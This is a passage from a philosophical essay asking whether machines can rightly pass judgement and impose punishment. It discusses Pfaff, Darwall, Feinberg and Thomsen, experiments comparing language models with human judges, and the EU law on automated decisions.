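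Strawson's distinction between the participant and objective attitudes only partly supports the relation premise. If a machine cannot resent or forgive, it cannot take the participant attitude to a burglar. But Strawson says that everyone can take the objective attitude to normal adults for a while, as a refuge from the strains of involvement or as an aid to policy, and he does not claim that doing so always wrongs them. A judge who hears forty shoplifting cases in a day probably takes the objective attitude at some point. Beglin (2024) also points out, in *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility*, that philosophers widely agree that Strawson left his account of the participant attitude incomplete.

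Stephen Darwall developed a fuller theory in a 2006 book, *The Second-Person Standpoint*. His example is a man standing on your foot. You could get him to see that you are in pain, which would give him the same reason to end it as anyone else who could help. Or you could demand that he get off. *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Darwall 2007) explains that the demand gives him a different kind of reason, because it depends on your authority to make it. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason. If the man accepts your authority, he also accepts that he is answerable to you and that you may complain if he stays where he is.

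Darwall then imagines a man who carefully avoids stepping on other people's feet but denies that anyone has a right to demand this. Darwall thinks the man does not respect people, because he recognises no authority in them. A machine that never broke a rule about how to treat people could fail to respect them in the same way. A chatbot does change its behaviour when a user makes a demand, but Darwall would ask whether it holds itself responsible for complying.

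According to Darwall, one person can hold another responsible only if both are able to enter into a relationship in which people answer to each other, even if one outranks the other. If a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups, she has to assume that he can see for himself that she has the authority to give the order. Otherwise she is merely threatening him. A review of Darwall's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that a private who ignores a valid order in some sense wrongs the sergeant, and does not just make a mistake.

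Darwall applies this to punishment, which he regards as a way of holding someone responsible. On his view, the desire to deter others cannot justify punishment alone, because the justification has to be one the offender could reasonably accept. If Darwall is right, a machine that cannot answer to anyone seems unable to hold a burglar responsible, even if it can lock him up.

This is the best support for the relation premise in a courtroom, because it explains why it matters who imposes a penalty. A serious reply starts from Darwall's claim that legal authorities punish in the name of the moral community. Perhaps, then, the state holds the burglar responsible and the judge only represents it. A driver who gets a parking fine by post owes the money to the council and can complain to the council, whether or not the clerk who printed the letter ever thought about her. A state could likewise use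 a sentencing program as its instrument and answer to the burglar through human officials. Pfaff would have to argue that somebody must still judge what this burglar deserves, and that otherwise the state has no judgement to announce.

Darwall's theory fits war less well, because a pilot who bombs a barracks demands nothing from the soldiers asleep inside, whereas a court demands that a burglar answer for what he did. Pfaff therefore needs Darwall's theory, or a similar one, for legal punishment and Nagel's for war. Of the abilities listed above, giving and answering reasons matters most in Darwall's theory, and recognition matters most in Nagel's. A machine that lacks one of these abilities might still have the other.

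### Repairing Pfaff's account

Pfaff writes that an interpersonal relationship "allows all sides to give and take reasons". Taken literally, this contradicts his claim that no communication is necessary, since the soldiers asleep in the barracks can't give the pilot any reasons.

Pfaff gives the best repair in a note to his essay, where he explains that he does not expect anyone to negotiate on a battlefield. He wants the person who decides to do harm to understand that she is harming another person and to consider reasons not to do it. On this reading, her ability to interact with people matters even when she cannot speak to anyone involved. Similarly, a good doctor must be able to listen to patients, and this makes her better at treating even an unconscious one, because she is used to noticing what matters to people.

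The relation premise would then require a decider who can discover a reason not to harm this particular person, even one that nobody listed in advance. Imagination matters because it helps her find such reasons, and conversation is only one source of them.

This makes the premise clearer, but also easier for machines to satisfy. Suppose a drone is looking for men with rifles and finds one leaning on his rifle because his leg is broken. No programmer foresaw this, but a modern AI model could plausibly recognise that he is using it as a crutch and advise against firing. Unlike software that follows a rule about red crosses, the model has found a reason that nobody listed, so Pfaff could object only that it does not recognise the man as a person.

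### Four deciders

Four cases show how much the repaired premise asks of people, and whether it still excludes machines.

A sniper may watch a man through a telescopic sight for an hour and see him shave, share his cigarettes and laugh. He doesn't know she is there, but she knows he is a person and can imagine being him. If he starts to carry a wounded friend to safety, she may decide not to shoot. Pfaff surely wants to include this case, and it shows why he was right to say that no communication is necessary. But the relationship may do little to protect the man, since she can consider all this and still kill him.

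The artillery crew is a much harder case. An officer radios coordinates, and the crew fires at people it cannot see. Every gunner has the general ability to notice a reason for mercy, but none of them has any information about the people they are firing at. If the general ability is enough to satisfy the premise, the officer who launches an autonomous weapon satisfies it too, and the premise does not rule out the weapon. If not, the crew wrongs everyone it kills, and an army that accepts the premise has to give up much more than autonomous weapons, including this kind of artillery fire.

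Pfaff could reply that the crew does not decide alone. A forward observer may be watching the ridge and can call off the next salvo if a school bus appears. By this reasoning, artillery with an observer is acceptable and artillery without one is doubtful, which seems about right. The reply also lets him distinguish a shell from some autonomous weapons. A shell lands within a minute or two of somebody's decision to fire it at that place, while a weapon that circles for six hours may attack someone who was at home in bed when the officer launched it. But this is only a difference of degree, and a mine that lies in a field for years is worse than either.

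The third decision-maker is a judge who decides a case from written documents, without meeting the defendant. She may read in a letter that he stole to pay for his mother's medicine, and ask herself what she would have done. She can give her reasons in writing, and he can respond to them on appeal. By the revised standard she treats him as a person, so a judge does not have to meet a defendant to treat him as one.

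Janna van Grunsven, a philosopher at Delft, thinks something important is lost when people stop meeting in court. *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (van Grunsven, 2026) draws on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought that seeing another person justly takes constant effort. People are too complicated to reduce to a fixed set of facts, and van Grunsven argues that looking a citizen in the eye can make a judge pause before applying a rule too broadly.

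She admits that judges also see people through their prejudices. The Americans with Disabilities Act was meant to give disabled people fair access to work, but employers won 92% of cases in the ten years after it came into force. That figure does not prove prejudice, because it doesn't account for how strong the cases were. Her general point still holds, because a judge who meets a defendant may see that he is ashamed and find a new reason for mercy, but may also notice his accent and be more severe for a bad reason. Meeting a defendant therefore seems more like a useful but risky way to learn about him than a condition of respecting him.

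The last decider is a hypothetical conversational AI that lets a defendant talk for as long as she likes, asks sensible questions and answers every point she makes. When she mentions that only she can look after her disabled brother, it replaces her prison sentence with community service and explains why. Unlike the machine Pfaff criticised, it doesn't work from a list drawn up beforehand, and it gives her a much better hearing than the judge who read her papers would.

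If interacting means exchanging words, the AI clearly interacts with her. It also seems to give reasons and respond to hers, though Strawson might suspect that it is only managing her, like the employee with the script. The evidence here is against him, because what she said changed the penalty.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, offer a stronger reason to deny that the machine reasons with her. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to commit to defending it and acting accordingly. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but she doesn't grab her favourite toy and run, so she has not grasped what she is saying. Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine cannot assert anything either, because nobody can hold it responsible for what it says. Its words give people a reason to believe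 or do something only if a human accepts responsibility for them.

On this view, the AI's explanation does not count as a reason for the sentence until somebody stands behind it. But Sparrow and Flenady assume that machines are not moral agents, so someone who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept their conclusion. A court could also announce that it stands behind every explanation its program produces, as a newspaper stands behind its reporters. If a judge signs an explanation without reading it, she is like the minister who accepts blame for deaths she never considered. If the judge reads it, weighs it and agrees, she has decided the case herself, and the AI has become a decision support system.

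The AI can therefore interact with people in the ordinary sense. But it may not be aware that there is a person in front of it, and it may be unable to answer for what it does to her. People give both as reasons for denying that machines are moral agents, so the relation premise adds less to Pfaff's argument than it first seems to. It explains why a moral agent should make the decision, but once a machine can hear people out and respond to what they say, the premise rules out the machine only when combined with the agency premise.

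### What people think of machines that decide

Pfaff relies heavily on the intuition that machine judgement is wrong. Psychologists have tested how many people share that intuition and what changes it.

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported nine studies. The first involved 242 people in the United States and Canada. The researchers told some of them that a human driver would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car, and told others that a computer program would. Participants rated how permissible this was from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.33 for the human driver and 2.80 for the program, a difference of 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology research.

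Other studies in the series covered parole, medicine and war. The aversion remained when the researchers told people that the decision had turned out well, which fits Pfaff's claim that machine judgement seems wrong even when it is correct.

Bigman and Gray found that people's aversion was linked to their belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. This seems to support the relation premise, but the attempts to reduce the aversion complicate that support. People were no more willing to let a machine decide when it was made to seem more capable of feeling. Making it seem more expert did increase their willingness, but only when its advantage over humans was especially obvious. Limiting the machine to giving advice also reduced the aversion. Perhaps people did not really believe the machine could feel, or perhaps feelings matter less to them than the link suggested.

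*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which people thought human judges were fairer than AI judges, a difference the paper calls the human-AI fairness gap. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave people a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. In a 2024 summary for the New York State Bar Association, the researchers wrote that such changes might even eliminate the gap. In some circumstances, people thought a robot court was no less fair than a human one.

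This suggests that people may object to a robot judge partly because they think nobody will listen to them or explain the decision. If so, they want an exchange of words and reasons, which a conversational AI can offer and a human judge sometimes does not. Chen and colleagues suggest that the public may not think human judges have an advantage in fairness that machines could never match.

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report two newer experiments, in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. In different versions, a human decided, an algorithm decided, or a human considered the algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. Participants still thought algorithms less fair than human judges, but giving a human the final say removed at least some of the difference.

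People may also dislike the way they expect machines to reason. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett ran four studies with 2,604 participants on AI systems that give moral advice. People expected these systems to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to harm one person if that does more good overall, and they distrusted advisers who reasoned that way. Many people seem to expect a machine to resemble Nagel's description of the utilitarian, a "benevolent bureaucrat" who distributes benefits to countless people he may have no relation to.

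These findings matter to a government considering machine judges, since people obey the law partly because they believe its procedures are fair. But they are much weaker evidence about whether a machine wrongs the people it judges, because people can misjudge how fairly they were treated. One defendant may be delighted with a courteous, attentive judge without knowing that the other side bribed him, while another may feel cheated by a fair hearing because she lost. Participants in these studies were also rating imaginary cases and faced no punishment themselves.

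The surveys matter more for some versions of the argument than for others. For Sparrow they are direct evidence, because he says shared attitudes partly determine what counts as respect. If people came to accept robot courts that listened to them, he would have less reason to call such courts disrespectful.

Pfaff can say that a majority may be mistaken about what respect requires. He points out that an Islamic State fighter would not know whether a human or a machine had sent the bomb that hit him, so the moral difference between them can't depend on what the fighter perceives. But if many people stop seeing machine judgement as wrong once the machine gives them a hearing and explains its decision, Pfaff needs an argument that they have overlooked something.

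## Punishment and the judge who imposes it

Taken literally, the premise that penalties must come from a moral agent (the consequence premise) rules out speed cameras that issue fines automatically. Yet few drivers who receive such a fine feel that a judge should have imposed it. Anyone who defends the premise has to explain why a burglar's eighteen-month prison sentence requires a moral agent when a speeding fine does not.

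### Fines and prison sentences

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known explanation in a 1965 essay. He thought a parking fine was a mere penalty, whereas punishment also has a symbolic meaning. He called punishment "a conventional device for the expression of attitudes of resentment and indignation", which an authority may express for itself or in the name of others. *Punishment as Language* separates this condemnation from the "hard treatment" that goes with it. A man with a dangerous infection and a man who has beaten up his neighbour may each spend a month in a similar locked room, but the state condemns only the violent one.

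Pomona College's *The Expressive Theory*, a set of course notes on the essay, describes how Feinberg used the distinction to explain strict liability, which is liability regardless of fault. People tolerate it for fines but not for imprisonment. A driver may have to pay a fine even though the wind blew her ticket off the dashboard, but it would be outrageous to jail a man for theft because he took someone else's umbrella by mistake. If a penalty does not depend on fault, nobody has to judge whether the person was at fault, so a machine can impose it.

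The boundary is not exactly between fines and prison, because some fines seem to express resentment. A class at Pomona College noted that people resent drivers who park in disabled bays or speed dangerously, and the fines for these seem to express that. A fixed fine can also do serious damage, since £200 that one driver would spend on a night out may be another's rent. The second driver's hardship is a good reason to let her explain her situation to an official, but it would be just as good a reason if her electricity bill had gone up by £200.

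The consequence premise is therefore more plausible if it covers only penalties that condemn. A council owes a driver a justification for her parking fine, but the same justification applies to everyone else who parked there, so officials can work it out in advance and let a machine apply it. A prison sentence is also a judgement of how badly a particular person behaved. One burglar may have broken in to steal a television and another to frighten a woman who had left him, and somebody has to decide how much blame each deserves.

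### Whether a machine can condemn anyone

Antony Duff, another philosopher of punishment, describes punishment as communication rather than expression. Communication is addressed to someone who can understand it and respond. A football fan can express his anger at a referee on television, but he can't communicate it, because the referee can't hear him. Duff thinks the state should use punishment to persuade an offender that he did wrong, in the hope that he will repent and make amends, while leaving him free to remain unpersuaded. Guenther, in *Criminal Law Crime and Punishment*, describes a similar idea of punishment as a moral interaction between persons. It involves the offender, the victim whose integrity he denied, and the rest of society, whose members also receive the message as moral agents.

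A machine can produce words of condemnation. A shop manager can condemn shoplifters by playing a recorded warning over a loudspeaker, but nobody thinks the loudspeaker condemns them. If machines are not moral agents, people can likewise use a sentencing program to convey their condemnation, but the program itself does not condemn anyone.

Feinberg's account could allow a machine that is not a moral agent to impose punishment, because he allows an authority to punish in other people's name. Duff's account is harder to satisfy, because the offender must be able to answer back. Suppose a burglar protests that his older brother forced him to do it. A language model might well shorten his sentence in response, but he has not persuaded anyone if the model is not a moral agent.

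### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

In a 2023 journal article, Isaac Taylor asked what happens to condemnation when a human judge reads out a sentence that a program has chosen. He imagined two judges. Judge Judy considers the facts of each case and decides the sentence herself. Judge Joe always hands down whatever a program called ProTRACTOR recommends, and never uses his own judgement. Taylor stipulated that the program is as good as Judy at finding the right sentence, so that any objection to Joe can't be about mistakes. His argument runs roughly like this:

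1. Sentencing should condemn offenders, and the length of a sentence should convey how wrong the crime was.
2. A sentence conveys a judge's condemnation only if it is the judge's own decision, based on his reasoning and values.
3. Joe's sentences are not his own decisions.
4. Joe therefore condemns nobody.

The second step relies on a distinction between being to blame for a decision and being its author. Joe would be to blame if he knowingly trusted a bad program. But if ProTRACTOR had a racial bias that nobody could have detected, its harsher sentences for black defendants would not show that Joe was racist, because they would not come from his values. People could reasonably ask Joe why he trusts the program, but he could not tell the burglar why the sentence was eighteen months and not twelve.

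Taylor's solution would let a machine set sentences without a judge deciding each case, as long as there is "meaningful public control". This means that people with the standing to act for the political community must be responsible for the sentences. They could be officials at a public agency who design a program to give longer sentences for worse crimes. Taylor saw two obstacles to this control: no official chose the rules if the program learns them from data, and a private company that builds the program may not be acting for the public. A private company built COMPAS, which some American courts use to estimate, from answers to 137 questions, how likely an offender is to commit another crime.

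Taylor's conclusion helps Pfaff less than the story of the two judges suggests, because Taylor needs only a public that stands behind the sentence, while Pfaff wants someone to consider reasons that concern him in particular. The officials who design the program can condemn burglary, and perhaps burglary at night by someone with a record, but they have never heard of the burglar whose sentence the program later decides.

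Real judges rarely give up their judgement as completely as Joe does, but courts have begun to worry about it. In February 2026 a US appeals court quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

Jesper Ryberg replied to Taylor in the same journal in 2024. He first doubted that the sentencing process has to condemn anyone, since the conviction or the punishment may already do so. If two years in prison convey the condemnation a man deserves, it is hard to see why the process of sentencing him must condemn him too.

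Ryberg's other objection was that Joe does condemn people. Joe can look at the offender and use exactly the same words as Judy, and the public will understand them in the same way. Condemning someone doesn't require anger or disgust, since judges condemn most petty thieves largely without emotion. It doesn't require the judge's own reasoning either. In some countries the law fixes the fine for shoplifting goods of a certain value, and a judge who tells a shoplifter that she did wrong and must pay $100 has surely condemned her. Judges who disagree with mandatory sentences for repeat offenders also condemn the people they sentence under those laws.

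Ryberg then compared sentencing to an official apology. Suppose a president apologises to a minority the state has mistreated and leaves an algorithm to work out the compensation. Nobody would think this made the apology insincere.

Compensation and prison sentences measure different things, which weakens the comparison. The payment depends on how much the victims lost, and a president can be fully sorry without knowing the figure. On Taylor's view, the length of a sentence is part of the condemnation, so Joe would be more like a president who asked a program how sorry to be. The examples of fixed penalties are stronger, but in each case legislators decided how seriously to take the crime. These examples show that the condemnation need not be the judge's own, which Taylor accepts.

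Ryberg's example also includes a human judge, Joe, who knows what the offender did and tells him to his face that it was wrong. Ryberg's reply is therefore a good defence of letting a program choose the length of a sentence after people have convicted someone. It is a much weaker defence of the machine that Pfaff imagined, which passes judgement with no human judge to speak for it.

### Bearing the moral weight

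Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that machine judgement has a fault no public agency could correct. Judges, she says, have duties to particular people because of their role, as doctors do. One is recognition respect, a term from an early paper by Darwall for the respect people are owed simply as persons. When a court sends someone to prison for life, somebody who appreciates what this means for the prisoner should make and communicate the decision. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight". It is more than being to blame if the decision is wrong, because someone has to bear the weight of correct decisions too.

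She thinks an AI system cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability. Even if it could, she would still ask whether people should hand the job to something that does not have the same relationships with them.

Many judges presumably pass sentence without feeling much. Susienka answers that a life-changing decision about another person should not leave anyone unmoved, "and so much the worse for us if it does". This is consistent, but it makes recognition depend on the judge's state of mind, which the defendant can't see. It is also unclear what the defendant gains from the judge's feelings, since he serves the same twenty years whether or not the judge is troubled by the sentence.

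Perhaps the better reason to want judges to feel the weight of punishing people is that it can lead them to question the law. Susienka argues that people who have to apply a law in particular cases keep asking whether it is a good one. A judge who jails her thirtieth teenager for carrying a little cannabis may begin to doubt that anyone should go to jail for it, and may say so. She can also refuse to go on, as some jurors have refused to convict people under laws they thought unjust. If a program applied the law, it could jail thousands of people without anyone having to watch.

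Susienka also complains that AI would judge her by her postcode or her parents' actions, when she deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". This fairly describes a program like COMPAS, but a language model can read the whole case file, including the letters from the defendant's mother. Her complaint is really about punishing people on the basis of statistics. Sabera develops this objection in *Beyond "Fairness"*, arguing that the state should punish people only for what they have done, and that adding time because of a prediction ignores their ability to reflect and behave differently. If Sabera is right, a human judge who adds a year because young men from a certain estate often reoffend commits the same wrong, so the argument does not show that the judge must be human.

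### The case for automated sentencing

Frej Klem Thomsen, a Danish philosopher, thinks a human judge is simply one method of reaching a just sentence. Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, considers a program that takes in facts about the offence and the offender and gives a sentence such as "four months imprisonment", which the court then carries out. Prosecutors would still choose the charge, and a judge might have to tell the program whether there were mitigating circumstances.

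His argument, slightly shortened, is this:

1. A properly designed program will come closer to the just sentence than human judges do.
2. There is a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest to the just sentence.
3. There is therefore a moral reason to use the program.
4. If there is a reason for using a method, and all else is equal, courts ought to use it.
5. So, all else being equal, courts ought to use the program.

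Thomsen defends the first step by answering the objection that every case is unique. A burglary has many features, including the burglar's hair colour and the victim's favourite cereal, but only a few matter to the sentence, and a theory of just punishment identifies which ones. Human judges must then weigh those few against one another. Thomsen thinks people do this badly because they rely on mental shortcuts and invent reasons afterwards, whereas a program can combine any number of factors exactly as its designers intended.

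Thomsen wants people to write the program's rules by hand, based on the ethics of punishment, rather than train it on past cases. Machine learning works well for forecasting rain because the records show whether it rained. Court records show what sentence an offender got but not whether it was just. Thomsen believes that courts punish much too harshly, so a program that learned from their records would repeat that injustice more efficiently.

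This choice helps him answer the usual objections. A handwritten program needs no more private information than a judge does. The state can publish the program's rules, whereas nobody can inspect a judge's brain. The program also can't learn prejudice from old records. It may still treat groups differently if, for example, poverty gives some of them longer criminal records, but a human judge who followed the same theory would too.

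Philosophers disagree about what makes a sentence just, so Thomsen suggests letting the program combine their theories according to how likely each is to be true. In his example, the designers give three theories probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%, and the theories recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison. The weighted average is

0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135 ≈ 101 days.

Thomsen adds that a real program would need to be more complicated, because under many theories a sentence that is too long is worse than one that is too short by the same amount.

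This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it would be odd to explain to an offender. The right punishment for his crime is not 101 days under any of the three theories. If he asked why he got that number, an honest answer would refer partly to his crime and partly to how confident some philosophers were in the theories. A panel of three human judges may also settle on a compromise that none of them would have chosen, but each judge can at least tell him what she thinks he deserved.

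Thomsen's argument depends on "all else being equal", and Pfaff's argument challenges that condition. Pfaff could accept that the program finds the just sentence more reliably and still hold that all else is not equal, because the offender has lost a judge who could treat him as a person. Thomsen invites opponents to offer such reasons, but he examines only those about privacy, secrecy, bias and doubts about whether ethics has right answers. He does not consider whether an offender is owed condemnation by a person.

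Vincent Chiao, a legal theorist, makes a more modest case for automated sentencing. He thinks people should compare it with courts as they are, not with an ideal that no court has met. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* replies that nobody can tell whether a change is an improvement without some idea of what courts aim to do, and proposes judging both humans and machines by whether their sentences are legitimate. This seems right. A program that sets more just sentence lengths is plainly an improvement if that is the only aim, but if courts also aim to have one person hold another responsible, the program does worse on that count, however just its sentence lengths are.

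A fairer sentence can still outweigh that loss. If a tired judge would give the burglar thirty months and a program would give him the eighteen he deserves, he would surely choose the program. It would be hard to tell him he should spend another year in prison for the sake of recognition.

Thomsen warns that politicians would control the design of a sentencing program. In many countries, politicians have won votes by promising harsher punishment, and judges have used their discretion to soften the results. With automated sentencing, there would be no judges left to do this. He concludes that automated sentencing is permissible in principle but that "it may well be the case that we ought not to try".

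### Mercy

Mercy is the hardest case for Thomsen's view. It means punishing someone less than she deserves, as when a judge agrees that a fraudster deserves three years but lets her go home because she is dying. Mercy is easy to confuse with mitigation. A woman who stole because her boyfriend threatened her deserves less punishment than an ordinary thief, so a court that sentences her more lightly is giving her what she deserves.

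Thomsen believes that every fact about a case is either irrelevant to the sentence or already covered by the theory of just sentencing. The theory can give mitigating circumstances a role even if nobody can list them all, because a human can tell the program when they are present. He illustrates this with mercy, citing Netanel Dagan and Shmuel Baron's chapter on algorithms and mercy in the same book on AI and sentencing. On this approach, an algorithm can deliver mercy if people have decided what calls for it and someone reports that it applies. The dying fraudster, for example, would go home because the designers included terminal illness as a reason for mercy.

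The mercy in the fraudster's case came from the people who wrote the rule, not from the algorithm. A creditor who forgives a debt gives up something he had a right to insist on. If a computer fault wipes out the debt instead, the borrower is just as relieved, but nobody has forgiven her. Similarly, a program that is not a moral agent can't give up a right to punish, because it never had one. The people who wrote the rule showed mercy to everyone with a terminal illness before they knew that the fraudster existed. This is a kind of real mercy, much like a general amnesty. It is also what Pfaff means by "pre-determined", and it won't help a defendant whose reason for mercy nobody predicted or noticed.

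A language model could identify such a reason, so the old contrast between flexible judges and rigid programs no longer resolves much of the debate. It is harder to decide how much mercy the model should show. If mercy follows a consistent standard, it begins to look like a right defendants can claim, but without a standard it may go to the defendant who reminds the judge of his son. Human judges face this problem one case at a time, while the designers of a sentencing model would have to choose a level of mercy for every court that used it.

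### Language models as judges

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran tested whether a model responds to sympathetic facts as judges do. They repeated an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges decided a war crimes appeal based on the case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief convicted of helping Bosnian Serb forces that committed crimes against Muslim civilians.

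The experimenters varied the defendant and an earlier ruling that the judges read. In some versions the defendant was Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. In others he was Borislav Vuković, a Serb who publicly ridiculed the court. The earlier ruling supported either upholding the conviction or overturning it. The defendant's character was legally irrelevant, so a judge who simply followed the law would ignore it.

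Posner and Saran's 2026 journal version of *Judge AI* reports that GPT-4o was not influenced by which defendant was appealing. The model decided each of the four versions of the case 25 times. When the earlier ruling supported conviction, it upheld Horvat's conviction every time and Vuković's 24 times. Human judges in the same situation upheld all of Vuković's convictions but only about 40% of Horvat's. Law students' decisions were much closer to the model's than to the judges'.

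Posner and Saran (2025) then tried to make GPT-4o more like a human judge. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, they report that even when they explicitly told it to consider sympathy, it acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

This is weaker evidence for Pfaff than it seems, even though the humans responded to the defendant as a person and the machine did not. The judges were deciding whether a conviction was legally sound, which should not depend on mercy. A judge choosing a sentence is often allowed to consider remorse, and a model that follows the law might then consider it too. Each version also had only about eight judges. The experimenters changed the defendant's nationality along with his character, so some judges may have been kinder to Horvat because he was not a Serb.

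The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. If it influenced them, they either did not notice or preferred not to admit it, and Vuković could not have challenged a reason they did not give. Human judges do badly here by Pfaff's own standard, which is that the people affected should be able to give and take reasons.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the exercise with a newer model and a more ordinary case, taken from an experiment in which 61 federal judges had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. A court had put the injured woman's pain and suffering at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her have all of it, but Kansas law would cap it at $250,000. The experimenters again made one side or the other more likeable, for example by describing someone as a paramedic or a drug dealer.

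OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, while the judges followed it in 52% of cases. This time likeability did not measurably affect the judges either. But they applied the cap in only 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges were trying to do justice, because they had read a gruesome account of the woman's injuries and thought it unfair to deny her most of the money.

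If that explanation is right, the judges were responding to a reason they were legally required to set aside, which is close to what Pfaff admires. The older GPT-4o also tended to avoid applying the cap, so this behaviour is not uniquely human. The newer reasoning models in the study followed the law most closely, so developers may be making models better at legal work while training out the behaviour that most resembles a judge's sense of justice.

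Unlike those two experiments, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* involved choosing a punishment. It compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. Thomsen would welcome that consistency, but it does not show whether the judges were being arbitrary or had noticed different reasons for leniency.

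Models can also hold a sympathetic fact against the defendant. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had language models play jurors and choose a charge before and after reading a statement from the defendant. The statements tended to make the verdict more severe, often because the models took remorse as evidence of guilt. Twelve Americans without legal training did the same on a sample of 25 cases. Treating remorse as evidence of guilt is reasonable for a juror who is still deciding what the defendant did, but a judge who already knows that he did it does not have that reason to count an apology against him.

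Posner does not conclude that the more obedient judge is the better one. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes an April 2026 lecture in which he noted that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He also said of cases that are too close to call, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Neither result in such a case is more correct, so he can't prefer a human judge for her accuracy. He wants a person to have made the decision so that other people can challenge her about it.

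## The law on penalties imposed by machines

European law has contained a rule close to Pfaff's for almost fifty years. In 1978 France barred its courts from basing decisions on automated profiles of a person's character, and since 2018 the EU has restricted decisions made without human involvement. But the EU lets member states authorise many of the decisions Pfaff condemns, and several governments now let computers impose penalties.

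### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the refusal of an online loan application without human involvement.

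Article 22 of the GDPR makes three exceptions, allowing a fully automated decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Under the first two, the person can give their side, contest the decision and insist that a human step in. Article 22 does not spell out these rights for the third exception, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that national laws must provide them too.

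The exception for national law matters most for penalties, since any authority that fines people does so under some law. A parliament can let a computer fine people for filing their tax returns late, so long as they can ask a human to review the fine afterwards. Pfaff would want a human to consider the case first. The order makes little difference to a £100 fine that the taxpayer can get back, but a prisoner who has to request a review may spend weeks in a cell before anyone considers his case.

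Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The campaign group EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among the member states seemed to drop the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet settled its own, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

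EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced this part of it with four new articles. The new articles generally permit automated decisions if people can challenge them and get a human to intervene, but are stricter about sensitive data such as medical records.

### Scores that humans merely follow

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice considered a version of this in the same 2023 judgment, which concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores. Citing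 trade secrecy, it refused to reveal which facts it counted and how heavily, and it said that its customers made the decisions.

The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer a loan when the score is low. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that if the score plays "a determining role" in whether the bank lends, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise people in OQ's position would have no reliable way to get the score explained. SCHUFA could explain it but would have no duty to, because it had not made the decision, while the bank would have the duty but not the information.

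This reasoning also bears on Judge Joe, who always hands down the sentence that ProTRACTOR recommends. Under the Court's test, the program decides his cases and Joe only announces the results. The Court was ruling on credit, not sentencing, but it rejected the idea that a decision is human just because a human issues it.

The Court also held that Article 22 is a "prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody complains. The American law professor Aziz Huq had read it as an opt-out three years earlier in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). The difference matters because an opt-out protects only people who know that a computer has judged them and that they can object.

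The Court based the prohibition on the risks of error and discrimination, not on Pfaff's reasons. Both risks could shrink as programs improve. Huq looked for a deeper reason in the history of the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, but found little evidence of what had motivated the rule. One scholar had suggested that lawmakers feared automation would reduce the part people play in important decisions. Huq calls this a tautology, and he is right that it does not explain why people should play that part. The relation premise would explain it, but nothing in this history suggests that lawmakers had it in mind.

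### Criminal courts

The burglar's sentence would come under the Law Enforcement Directive, a companion law to the GDPR. Article 11 tells member states to prohibit fully automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decisions and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Someone facing a criminal charge therefore can't lose this protection just by consenting, as a customer might under the GDPR.

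The directive's data protection rules would not by themselves stop a country from passing a law that let a program sentence burglars, provided that each burglar could then ask for a human to intervene. Other laws probably would, above all those guaranteeing the right to a hearing before an independent tribunal.

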